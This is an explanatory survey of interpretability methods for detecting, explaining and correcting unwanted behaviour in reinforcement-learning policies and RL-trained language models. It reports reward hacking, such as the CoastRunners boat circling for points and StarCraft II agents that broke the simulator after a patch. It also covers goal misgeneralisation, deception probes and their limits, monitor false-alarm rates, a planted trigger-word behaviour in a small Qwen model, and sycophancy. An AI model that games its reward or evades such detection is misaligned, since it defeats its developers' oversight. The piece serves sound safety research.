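# Using interpretability tools to detect unwanted behaviour in reinforcement-learning policies

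## Reinforcement-learning policies and what an explanation can show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The method has produced agents that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. Developers specify what earns reward and leave the agent to learn how to act at each moment, so a trained agent may do things they did not intend. Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what such an agent does and why.

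In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway, rewarding speed and penalising collisions. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane, and later learned to speed up. Collisions then became more frequent, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. The increase in collisions is an example of unwanted behaviour, meaning a recurring pattern of actions that the developers did not intend, whether or not it earns reward.

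### The basic terms

The state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the nearest cars. The action is what it does next, such as changing lanes or accelerating. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The policy, written π(a | s), is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect on average from state s if it goes on following its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. Training tries to raise the expected return.

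A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards in one episode, such as one drive. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one point in training. Most explanations cover a single checkpoint and can go out of date quickly because of policy churn, in which the preferred action changes in many states from one training update to the next. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so that developers can repeat the run or vary it.

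A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the other terms correspond. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. An episode is one complete response, and its trajectory is a transcript. The reward usually comes once, at the end, such as a 1 for a correct final answer. When a response has several thousand tokens, a single number gives little information about which of them contributed to the reward.

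### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

The highway agent did what its reward favoured, and a flawed reward is the most familiar cause of unwanted behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward or environment without doing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the reward are hard to separate from flaws in the environment. In CoastRunners, for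 example, the same reward would have been harmless if the targets had not reappeared.

A reward function can be flawed before any policy is trained on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. This finding concerns reward functions rather than trained policies, and a policy may never come across the flaw. A policy's capability can affect whether it exploits a flaw. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that small policies let the other car merge, while larger ones trained on the same flawed reward exploited it by stopping that car.

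Unwanted behaviour can also come from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition requires that the reward in the new situations is low and that the agent's trajectories are more probable, on average, under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of arbitrary, unoptimised policies.

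The result held across seeds, but the agent's goal is less certain than its behaviour. Both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end" fit the trajectories, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. An agent's training history also makes its goal harder to identify. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then another. They found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked.

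In other cases the policy has no coherent goal to find, because training has collapsed. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) traced such collapses in game-playing agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that tries to keep each update small. The network's representation of the game became so poor that the policy could hardly tell one state from another, PPO's limit on update size stopped working, and further training could not repair the damage. The trigger may be slight. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single spike in the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, permanently ruined a PPO run on a simulated running robot, while two other algorithms with similar returns kept learning. A collapse does not always recur when training is repeated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions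 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run on a small Gemma 4 language model in which accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero, but a rerun with the same seeds did not collapse.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

Developers usually monitor a training run by plotting average reward against training steps. If the reward is flawed, the policy exploits it, and the graph rises as the behaviour gets worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models with few GPUs, reports a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the usual advice to log real measures of the task separately from the reward.

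That advice does not help with a misgeneralised goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that when the situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one are rare in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal is still close to optimal on average. Such situations did not occur in the original CoinRun levels, so a separate count of coins collected would have looked as good as the reward curve.

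A collapse normally appears on the graph, as it did in the Gemma run, except when the model supplies its own reward during training. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies a method that samples several answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the samples that agree with it. A model that gives the same answer every time therefore earns the maximum reward. When there are many training problems, the reward rises to its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. A flawed reward and a collapse are hard to distinguish in this kind of training.

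### What an explanation is about

"Why did it do that?" can refer to several things, and a good answer to one version may be useless for another. The thing that an explanation is about is its explanation target. For the driving agent, a developer might ask:

| Explanation target | Question |
|---|---|
| One action | Why did the car move left at this moment? |
| One trajectory | Which moments in this drive led to the crash? |
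| One behaviour | Why does the car so often accelerate towards a vehicle close ahead? |
| The whole policy | How does the car generally decide what to do? |

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers that explain actions, 192 that explain policies and 11 that explain trajectories. They found no method that lets a user specify a behaviour and get an explanation of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an action, a sequence or a policy, with no separate category for behaviour.

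Unwanted behaviour is by definition a pattern, so it is hard to detect by explaining either single decisions or the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to a tenth of all requests. No single choice of the song needs explaining, because the song itself is good, and an account of the whole policy would bury the fault among everything the service does well. They propose a behaviour measure, a function that gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows a chosen behaviour.

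### The tools

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect the policy's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced a version for game-playing agents that blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and records how much the policy's output changes. The same procedure works for the value estimate. The viewer has to infer why those parts matter, and Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that conclusions drawn from such maps are highly subjective.

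A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate the original. The VIPER algorithm, for example, builds trees from the original policy's decisions and concentrates on states where a bad action would most reduce the expected return, measured as V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a). The tree's usefulness depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the original policy does. Milani and colleagues add that an imitator is trained only on the states in its examples and may make mistakes in new ones. A deeper tree tends to match the policy more closely but is harder to read.

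A policy summary is a selection of short clips showing the agent at important moments. One common rule ranks states by importance, I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap in value between the best and worst available actions. This rule suits dramatic errors, but a bad habit made up of many low-stakes choices, like the repeated song, could easily rank too low to be included.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations, the numbers that the layers of a network compute on the way from input to output. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features,

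f(x) = σ(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and σ sets low values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from the features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt copy and also penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs for a small Qwen3 language model with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and aimed for 80 or 160 active ones. A feature counts as interpretable, in the definition given by *Position* (2025), if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Somebody still has to work out which concept.

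A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive text, record the model's activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell them apart. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) did this with deceptive and non-deceptive arguments written by language models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90 percent on versions trained to reason. High accuracy does not establish which property the probe detects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of a feature that tracks whether a statement is true, whoever made it. A probe that relied on such a feature would flag an honest mistake as a lie.

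SAEs and probes analyse the policy's internals, so they require access to the network. Surrogates and clip summaries are based on behaviour, though the selection rules above also use value estimates. Saliency maps made by blurring require only the altered inputs and the resulting outputs, while others require gradients through the network. The difference between internal and behavioural evidence matters most for misgeneralised goals. On the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right can produce the same trajectories, so no tool that uses only those trajectories can tell them apart. Examining the internals might distinguish them, or the developer can move the coin and see where the agent goes.

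### Detecting, explaining and correcting

Detecting a behaviour means establishing that it occurs and how often. Explaining it means finding its cause, and correcting it means changing the policy so that it stops. Succeeding at one of these does not ensure success at the others. A developer who notices the boat going in circles can halt the run without knowing why it circles. Some methods identify the training experiences that most influenced a policy's decisions, but Milani and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how to change the training to remove a bad behaviour.

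Explaining unwanted behaviour is still worthwhile because each cause needs a different fix. The CoinRun agents already had the right reward, so changing it would not have helped. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by changing the levels instead, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach agents to find coins anywhere. After a collapse, the algorithm or its settings may need to change.

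Even a correct diagnosis may help only briefly. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that grew back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover in order to damage them again. The researchers understood the exploit and patched it, but the agents then found a way to break the simulator.

A monitor is a detector that checks a policy's outputs or activations for unwanted behaviour. It can miss the behaviour, or raise a false alarm by flagging a case where the behaviour is absent. Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

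The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a reward hack, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of the hacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other transcripts. It flags 90 transcripts correctly and 495 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. Boxo and colleagues measured accuracy on a test in which guessing scores 50 percent. A developer cannot work out from such a figure what share of flags would be correct in a run where hacks are rare.

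## Theory: defining a behaviour and tracing it to training data

A developer has to specify a behaviour before getting an explanation of it. Rachum and colleagues start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described being a smoker as a tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. They derive four properties of a behaviour from this view. It is action-based, because it consists of actions the agent tends to choose. It is recurring, because it appears in many episodes, and graded, because a policy can show it strongly or weakly. It is also scoped, because only certain situations or parts of the action are relevant to it.

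The music service that overplays *The Final Countdown* fits this description. Its fault is how often it plays the song across many requests, not what it does on any single one, so it is useful to ask why the average probability of playing the song is 0.1 when it should be far smaller.

### Expressing a behaviour as a number

Formally, a behaviour measure is any function m: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. Rachum and colleagues adapted the idea from evolutionary computation, where researchers use such functions to search for policies that act in different ways. Their examples share a general form:

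m(π) = average over o in D of g(π(· | o))

An observation o is what the agent receives at one moment, which in simple environments is the whole state. D is a set of observations that the developer fixes in advance, and g turns the policy's action probabilities into a number. Because D doesn't depend on the policy, calculating m requires no new episodes and adds no sampling noise. The developer can also calculate the gradient ∇m, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises m fastest.

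To measure tailgating, Rachum and colleagues average 1 − π(slower | o) over a set D of observations in which the car is close behind another. The table below shows this calculation for three observations, using invented probabilities for an early checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B.

| Car close ahead, and… | A: slow down | A: change lane | A: keep speed or accelerate | B: slow down | B: change lane | B: keep speed or accelerate |
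|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the next lane is free | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| the next lane is blocked | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the next lane has a small gap | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The measure doubles from 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 at checkpoint A to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 at checkpoint B, but the whole increase comes from lane changes, which the formula counts as tailgating because they are not braking. A narrower measure, the probability of keeping speed or accelerating, is 0.2 at both checkpoints. A developer who used only the first measure would search for the cause of an increase in tailgating that had not happened.

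Contrastive measures help with this because they include the alternative the developer expected. An action contrast subtracts the probability of one action from that of another in the same situation. With the next lane free, the probability of changing lane minus that of slowing down goes from −0.6 at checkpoint A to +0.5 at checkpoint B, so the policy has switched from braking to overtaking. An observation contrast compares the probability of the same action in two situations. The probability of slowing down is 0.1 higher with the lane blocked than with it free at checkpoint A, and 0.5 higher at checkpoint B. The later policy's braking therefore depends much more on whether it can change lane.

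None of these numbers measures how often the car tailgates. A policy that tailgates once an hour can have the same score as one that tailgates every minute, so measuring the frequency still requires trajectories.

### The collision measure in the highway run

Rachum and colleagues built one measure for a real training run. Their simulator, HighJax, has a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles, and the agent can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The reward at each timestep is

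r = −1 (if there is a collision) + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

where speed runs from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and lane from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. Survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million timesteps and to 0.85 by 4 million, after which the agent began to speed up and collisions increased. Driving at 30 metres per second instead of 20 earns an extra 0.4 per timestep, so three timesteps at full speed outweigh the collision penalty, although a crash also ends the episode and any further reward.

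To define the collisions as a behaviour they could measure, Rachum and colleagues hand-picked six observations, each from two timesteps before a crash. The agent had moved left in two of them, moved right in two and accelerated in two. In both acceleration cases, the car is in the far right lane with another vehicle close ahead. The measure averages the probability of the fatal action within each pair, then averages the three results. Rachum and colleagues call this measure one of many overlapping ways to express the behaviour.

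They plot the measure over training but do not implement an explanation method. They infer why collisions increased by comparing the parts of the reward. The rest of the proposal describes how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a behaviour measure, but they leave building and testing these adaptations to others.

### Problems with a fixed set of observations

If a measure of behaviour is flawed, any explanation of that measure will be flawed in the same way. For example, two policies can show what a person would call the same behaviour, but in different situations. If D only contains situations where the car ahead is 20 metres away, a policy that overtakes at 10 metres may get a misleadingly low score for overtaking.

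A more serious problem is that a policy may never encounter the observations in D. Training then does little to shape its actions there, so its action probabilities may be arbitrary. This may affect the highway measure. The car is in the far left lane in both of the measure's "move right" observations, but the agent was learning to keep to the far right between 1 and 4 million timesteps. Part of the score in that period may therefore reflect situations that the agent had almost stopped encountering. Rachum and colleagues suggest statistical methods for reweighting observations, but these would have to estimate which situations each policy visits.

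Behaviours with several steps need several measurements. Overtaking, for example, means moving left, speeding up and moving back. Suppose one policy has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for these steps, and another has 0.6 for each. Both average 0.6, but the first policy never moves back, so it never completes the manoeuvre. Measurement is harder for language models, where a behaviour can spread over hundreds of tokens. The proposed measure for sycophancy is the probability of the phrase "You're right to push back", but a model could stop using that phrase and still flatter users in other words.

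The developer also has to think of the behaviour before measuring it. Some methods find recurring patterns automatically, but somebody must still decide which are faults.

### Which inputs the behaviour depends on

A developer who has measured tailgating might want to know which of the car's inputs it depends on. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The calculation adds the players one at a time, records how much each changes the result on joining, and averages over every possible order:

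φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that excludes player i, n is the number of players, and v(C) is the result group C achieves.

When the method explains a policy, the players are input features and v(C) is the result when the agent knows only the features in C. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses expected return as the result, in a method called SVERL-P. Using return can give the wrong answer to a question about behaviour. For example, a road sign that determines which of two equally short routes a car takes contributes nothing to expected return. Rachum and colleagues would replace return with m. Distance to the car ahead might then contribute +0.23 to the behaviour and relative speed −0.11.

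Part of the theory for this already existed. The 2025 framework defines Shapley values for the probability of one action in one state. Shapley values are linear, so if a measure averages action probabilities, each feature's Shapley value for that measure is the average of its Shapley values for the individual observations.

The results depend heavily on what the agent would do with some inputs hidden, so two agents that act identically can get different explanations. In another example from the framework, a sign at a junction shows a direction and a distance, and two agents both turn right with certainty when they see the whole sign. When they see neither piece of information, each turns right half the time, so the explanation divides the 0.5 increase in probability between the direction and the distance. One agent uses only the direction, so the direction gets the full 0.5. The other agent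 turns right if it sees either piece of information, so each piece gets 0.25.

SVERL-P fills in hidden features by averaging over the states that the policy visits. As a result, a feature that the policy ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the policy uses. The values can also change between checkpoints because the policy visits different states, even if its action probabilities at the observations in D stay the same.

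Computing time is another obstacle, because the number of groups doubles with each feature. A HighJax observation contains 25 numbers, which gives more than 33 million groups. The 2023 experiments used exact calculation in small environments such as gridworlds, Taxi and a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to estimate the values and update it as the policy changes. Their proof that the ideal network gives exact values covers only states that the policy visits, so it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for a hand-picked crash that the current policy never reaches.

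### The smallest change that would remove it

Another way to explain a behaviour is to find out what would have to be different for it to stop. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, introduced a method called COUNTERPOL that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return. In the adapted version, the developer chooses a target level m* for the behaviour and searches for the policy that minimises

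|m(π) − m*| + k × D(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original policy. D(π₀ ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and k sets how strongly the search penalises change. Comparing the two policies might show, for example, that reducing collisions requires less acceleration when a vehicle is close ahead and almost no change elsewhere. A developer would learn where the behaviour is concentrated, though not what in training caused it.

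The original method reached its targets in five simulated control tasks. One agent scored 500 at balancing a pole, and Deshmukh and colleagues produced versions of it that scored about 56, 246 and 452 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. Some of the changes were easy to interpret. A walking robot that half-knelt on its right leg walked upright when given a higher target and knelt more when given a lower one. All of these targets were returns, so the results do not show that the method works for a behaviour measure.

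The adaptation also has a weakness that return does not have. Rachum and colleagues point out that calculating m needs no new episodes, but the penalty for change still has to cover some set of states. Deshmukh and colleagues average it over states that the policy visits. If the six crash observations are rare among those states, the way to lower the collision measure with the smallest penalty could be to change the policy in those six situations and leave every other crash as it was.

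The result is also not necessarily the smallest change to the original policy. To reach distant targets, COUNTERPOL regularly replaces π₀ with the latest version of the modified policy, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the original. Several different policies may also meet the target equally well.

### Which training records produced it

Training-data attribution comes closest to explaining where a behaviour came from. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of records and updating the policy on them. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an advantage estimate, which is an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The proposed influence of record zᵢ on a behaviour is

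Iᵢ = ⟨∇m(π), ∇L(zᵢ)⟩

where L is the objective that PPO tries to increase. The brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. In a network with two parameters, suppose that ∇m = (2, −1). A record with gradient (1, 0) scores 2, so training on it strengthens the behaviour. One with gradient (0, 1) scores −1 and weakens it, and one with gradient (1, 2) scores 0. A developer could collect the highest-scoring records and look for what they have in common, such as rewards for speed in heavy traffic.

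The formula comes from *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used two targets in place of m: the log-probability of one action in one state, and an estimate of return. Its test of the action target is the closest existing result to an explanation of a driving behaviour. The test tracked which records led a highway agent to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. As learning levelled off, most scores fell close to zero and were dominated by noise. The same three stages appeared in a task of swinging up a jointed arm. A developer who waits until a behaviour is fully established may therefore find little in the latest batch to explain it.

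Hu and colleagues found that, with the return target, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. In a small grid game, for example, some of these records rewarded steps away from the goal. Removing harmful records before each update cut the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20 to 67 percent across their environments, while removing records at random made training worse. This is good evidence that the scores contain useful information about return, but weaker evidence about behaviours, because no experiment removed the records behind a chosen behaviour to see whether it disappeared. The scores were also less dependable when training was unstable. In one round when the highway agent's performance dipped, filtering lowered its return.

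The method covers only one round of training, although a record can also affect which data the agent collects later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in a lunar-landing task that looked harmful within a round but helped in the long run. They developed an estimator that follows a record's effect through later updates, and compared its predictions with the results of removing groups of records and retraining over two rounds. The correlations were about 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, the method that Hu and colleagues had adapted. Even the higher correlations are too weak to support a confident judgement about a single record.

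Another source of error is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The influence formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most current training uses Adam or a variant. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) offers a correction for one variant, AdamW, though its experiments do not include reinforcement learning.

### A test with a known cause

Researchers need a behaviour whose cause they already know to check whether attribution finds the right records. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted one in a small Qwen2.5 language model by training it to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model trained with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of its responses could earn a bonus for containing QZXBT. In an earlier, closely matched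 set-up, removing the responses that had earned the bonus and retraining reduced the behaviour on all three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The attribution methods found the steps at which the model was learning, but within those steps they did no better than chance at identifying responses that had earned the bonus. Across all steps, between 38 and 42 percent of the responses they ranked highest had earned it, compared with about 9 percent by chance. Ranking responses by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did better than every attribution method on two of the three seeds. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward and so produced larger updates.

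Nautiyal then scored individual responses, newly generated from a saved checkpoint. By that stage most responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it were improbable under the model. Each response's probability under the model identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. After a correction for this probability, the chance that attribution ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is guessing. On a new set of responses from the second seed's checkpoint, the figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. A developer with one run and one set of responses could have concluded either that attribution identified the behaviour or that it did no better than guessing.

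Nautiyal found that, on every seed, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from responses in which the word occurred naturally. A target made by placing the word at the start of a reply barely matched the gradient on two seeds and pointed the opposite way on the third. Hand-written observations for a behaviour measure could fail in the same way, because an example that looks right to a developer may differ from the situations in which the policy shows the behaviour. The planted behaviour was a single token, and it is unknown whether the match would hold for a behaviour like sycophancy, which is spread across a whole response.

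## Measurements of how fast policies change during training

A developer who explains a policy at one checkpoint needs to know whether the explanation still holds at the next. Suppose a saliency map suggests that the highway agent accelerates because it ignores the car ahead. A few updates later, the agent may brake in the same situation, or it may still accelerate but for a different reason. It is easier to measure whether the agent's actions have changed than whether its reasons have, because comparing actions requires only the action probabilities at both checkpoints.

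Researchers measure policy change in a state as the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others:

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

Here π is the earlier policy and π′ is the later one. W is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two policies have no action in common. Averaging W over a set of states gives the overall change in the policy. In the invented tailgating table above, W is 0.6 when the next lane is free, 0.1 when it is blocked and 0.3 when there is a small gap, so the average is 0.33.

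A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so W is 0 or 1 in each state, and its average is the share of states in which the action changed. If the driving agent always took its most probable action, it would switch from braking to changing lane in two of the three situations, and the average would be 0.67. Comparing only preferred actions can therefore overstate how much a policy's probabilities have changed.

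### Policy churn in Atari agents

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues identified the rapid change of greedy policies and named it policy churn. They trained two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three seeds per game. Both agents estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and usually take the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimate. Both also keep an older copy of their network, which the researchers compared with the current network when the copy was exactly one update behind. Among states drawn from the agents' stored experience, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 percent for DoubleDQN and about 6 percent for R2D2.

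This was much faster than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10 percent of states. The median answer was 1,000, and answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

Policies also kept changing late in training, after scores had levelled off. About 5 percent of greedy actions still changed per update, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal. Much of this change therefore did not improve the score.

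If each update changed the action in 10 percent of states, independently of earlier changes, about 35 percent of states (0.9¹⁰) would keep their action through ten updates. For R2D2, however, the share of states whose action differed from the starting policy rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20 and 60 percent. A policy 100 updates later differed from the starting policy only slightly more than a policy 20 updates later did. This suggests that real changes are more concentrated, with the action changing repeatedly in some states and staying the same in others.

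Schaul and colleagues could see in which states the policy changed in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle moves sideways to catch a falling ball. Late in training, most changes occurred while the ball was still high and the exact move hardly mattered. Changes at critical moments became steadily rarer. If the same is true in other environments, an explanation of a decisive action should stay accurate for longer than the average rate of policy change implies. A habit made up of low-stakes choices, like the music service's repeated song, would be harder to explain reliably from one checkpoint.

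### Why so many actions change

Schaul and colleagues tested whether churn arises because Atari games offer several actions with the same effect. Most switches were not between equivalent actions, and giving an agent more redundant actions barely affected the rate of churn. They also tested whether the agent's changing behaviour caused churn by altering the data it learns from. Churn remained high when they continued training on data from a frozen policy. It also remained high when they replaced the training targets, which normally shift with the network's own estimates, with actual returns.

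Two other changes did reduce churn. A training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the others lowered it substantially, which suggests that many switches happen where actions have nearly equal values. Freezing every layer of the network except the last reduced it more. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a deep network, in which learning about one state can alter the output for every other state. DoubleDQN learned from only 32 recorded steps at each update, yet its greedy action changed in about a tenth of the states they sampled.

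Churn can help the agent, because a policy that keeps changing tries more actions. In most of the games, performance collapsed when the researchers removed both churn and deliberate random actions from the agent's behaviour. However, the agents produced far more churn than this benefit required. They kept most of the benefit when they acted with a copy of their network that was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates.

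### Policy-gradient methods and language models

DoubleDQN and R2D2 derive their actions from value estimates, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust action probabilities directly. An early result from Schaul and colleagues casts doubt on whether policy-gradient methods in general churn much less, although PPO aims to keep new policies close to old ones, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. IMPALA, an agent that learns both a policy and a value function, changed its preferred actions about as often as the other Atari agents. The changes disappeared only as the learning rate fell to zero.

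Tang and Berseth (2024) explain in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* why PPO's limit does not prevent churn. PPO restricts the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, but only for states in the current training batch. If earlier updates have multiplied an action's probability in some state by 1.15, training on a batch without that state might multiply it by another 1.1. The combined ratio is then about 1.27, which is over the limit, and nothing in the algorithm corrects it.

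In experiments on simulated robots, Tang and Berseth found clear churn in PPO, which again faded as the learning rate fell. The robots' actions are continuous, so this churn can't be expressed as a percentage of changed actions and compared with the Atari results. Adding a penalty for changes outside the batch reduced the churn and raised returns on most tasks. With a network eight times wider than usual, the average return of a simulated humanoid rose from about 3,200 to 5,200. Lowering the learning rate was a poor substitute for the penalty. For TD3, another algorithm for continuous control, a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduced the return of a walking robot from about 4,060 to 1,310. Tang and Berseth measured performance, so it is still unknown whether the penalty also keeps explanations of a policy accurate for longer.

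Errors in value estimates can spread in the same way. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in Four Rooms, a small maze, whose performance collapsed at the 80th round of training. The cause was value churn, in which updates to the value network distort its estimates for other states. The agent's estimated value later recovered, but only because it had learned to avoid the affected part of the maze. An explanation of the policy made before the collapse would no longer have described how the agent moved.

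The Atari percentages do not transfer to language models. An Atari agent picks the highest-valued of at most 18 actions, so a tiny change in its estimates can change its choice. A language model usually samples from probabilities over many thousands of tokens, and it can already write fluent text when reinforcement learning begins. *GRPOformer* (2025) adds a churn penalty to GRPO, the algorithm used in Nautiyal's test, because GRPO's updates can change action probabilities drastically. However, its model chooses settings for other training runs, so the paper is not evidence about chat models.

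Even a low rate of change per token could alter many responses. In another simplified example, an update has a 0.1 percent chance of changing the most probable token in each state, independently of other states. If the model always writes its most probable token, a 1,000-token response has only a 37 percent chance of staying the same. Once one token differs, the rest of the response continues from a different state.

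### Regions where the action stays the same

A developer cannot tell from an average rate of change how stable one particular action is. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, December 2025) examines this by changing the state while keeping the policy fixed. The method is for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, and it requires states made up of a few separate variables. Changing a number by one, or swapping one category for another, counts as one step.

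The method searches outwards from the chosen state one step at a time, continuing through every state in which the policy takes the same action. These states form the robustness region. The nearest states in which the action differs are the minimal counterfactuals, which give the smallest changes to the state that would change the action. Because the method queries the policy itself and not a surrogate, its results are exact for that checkpoint.

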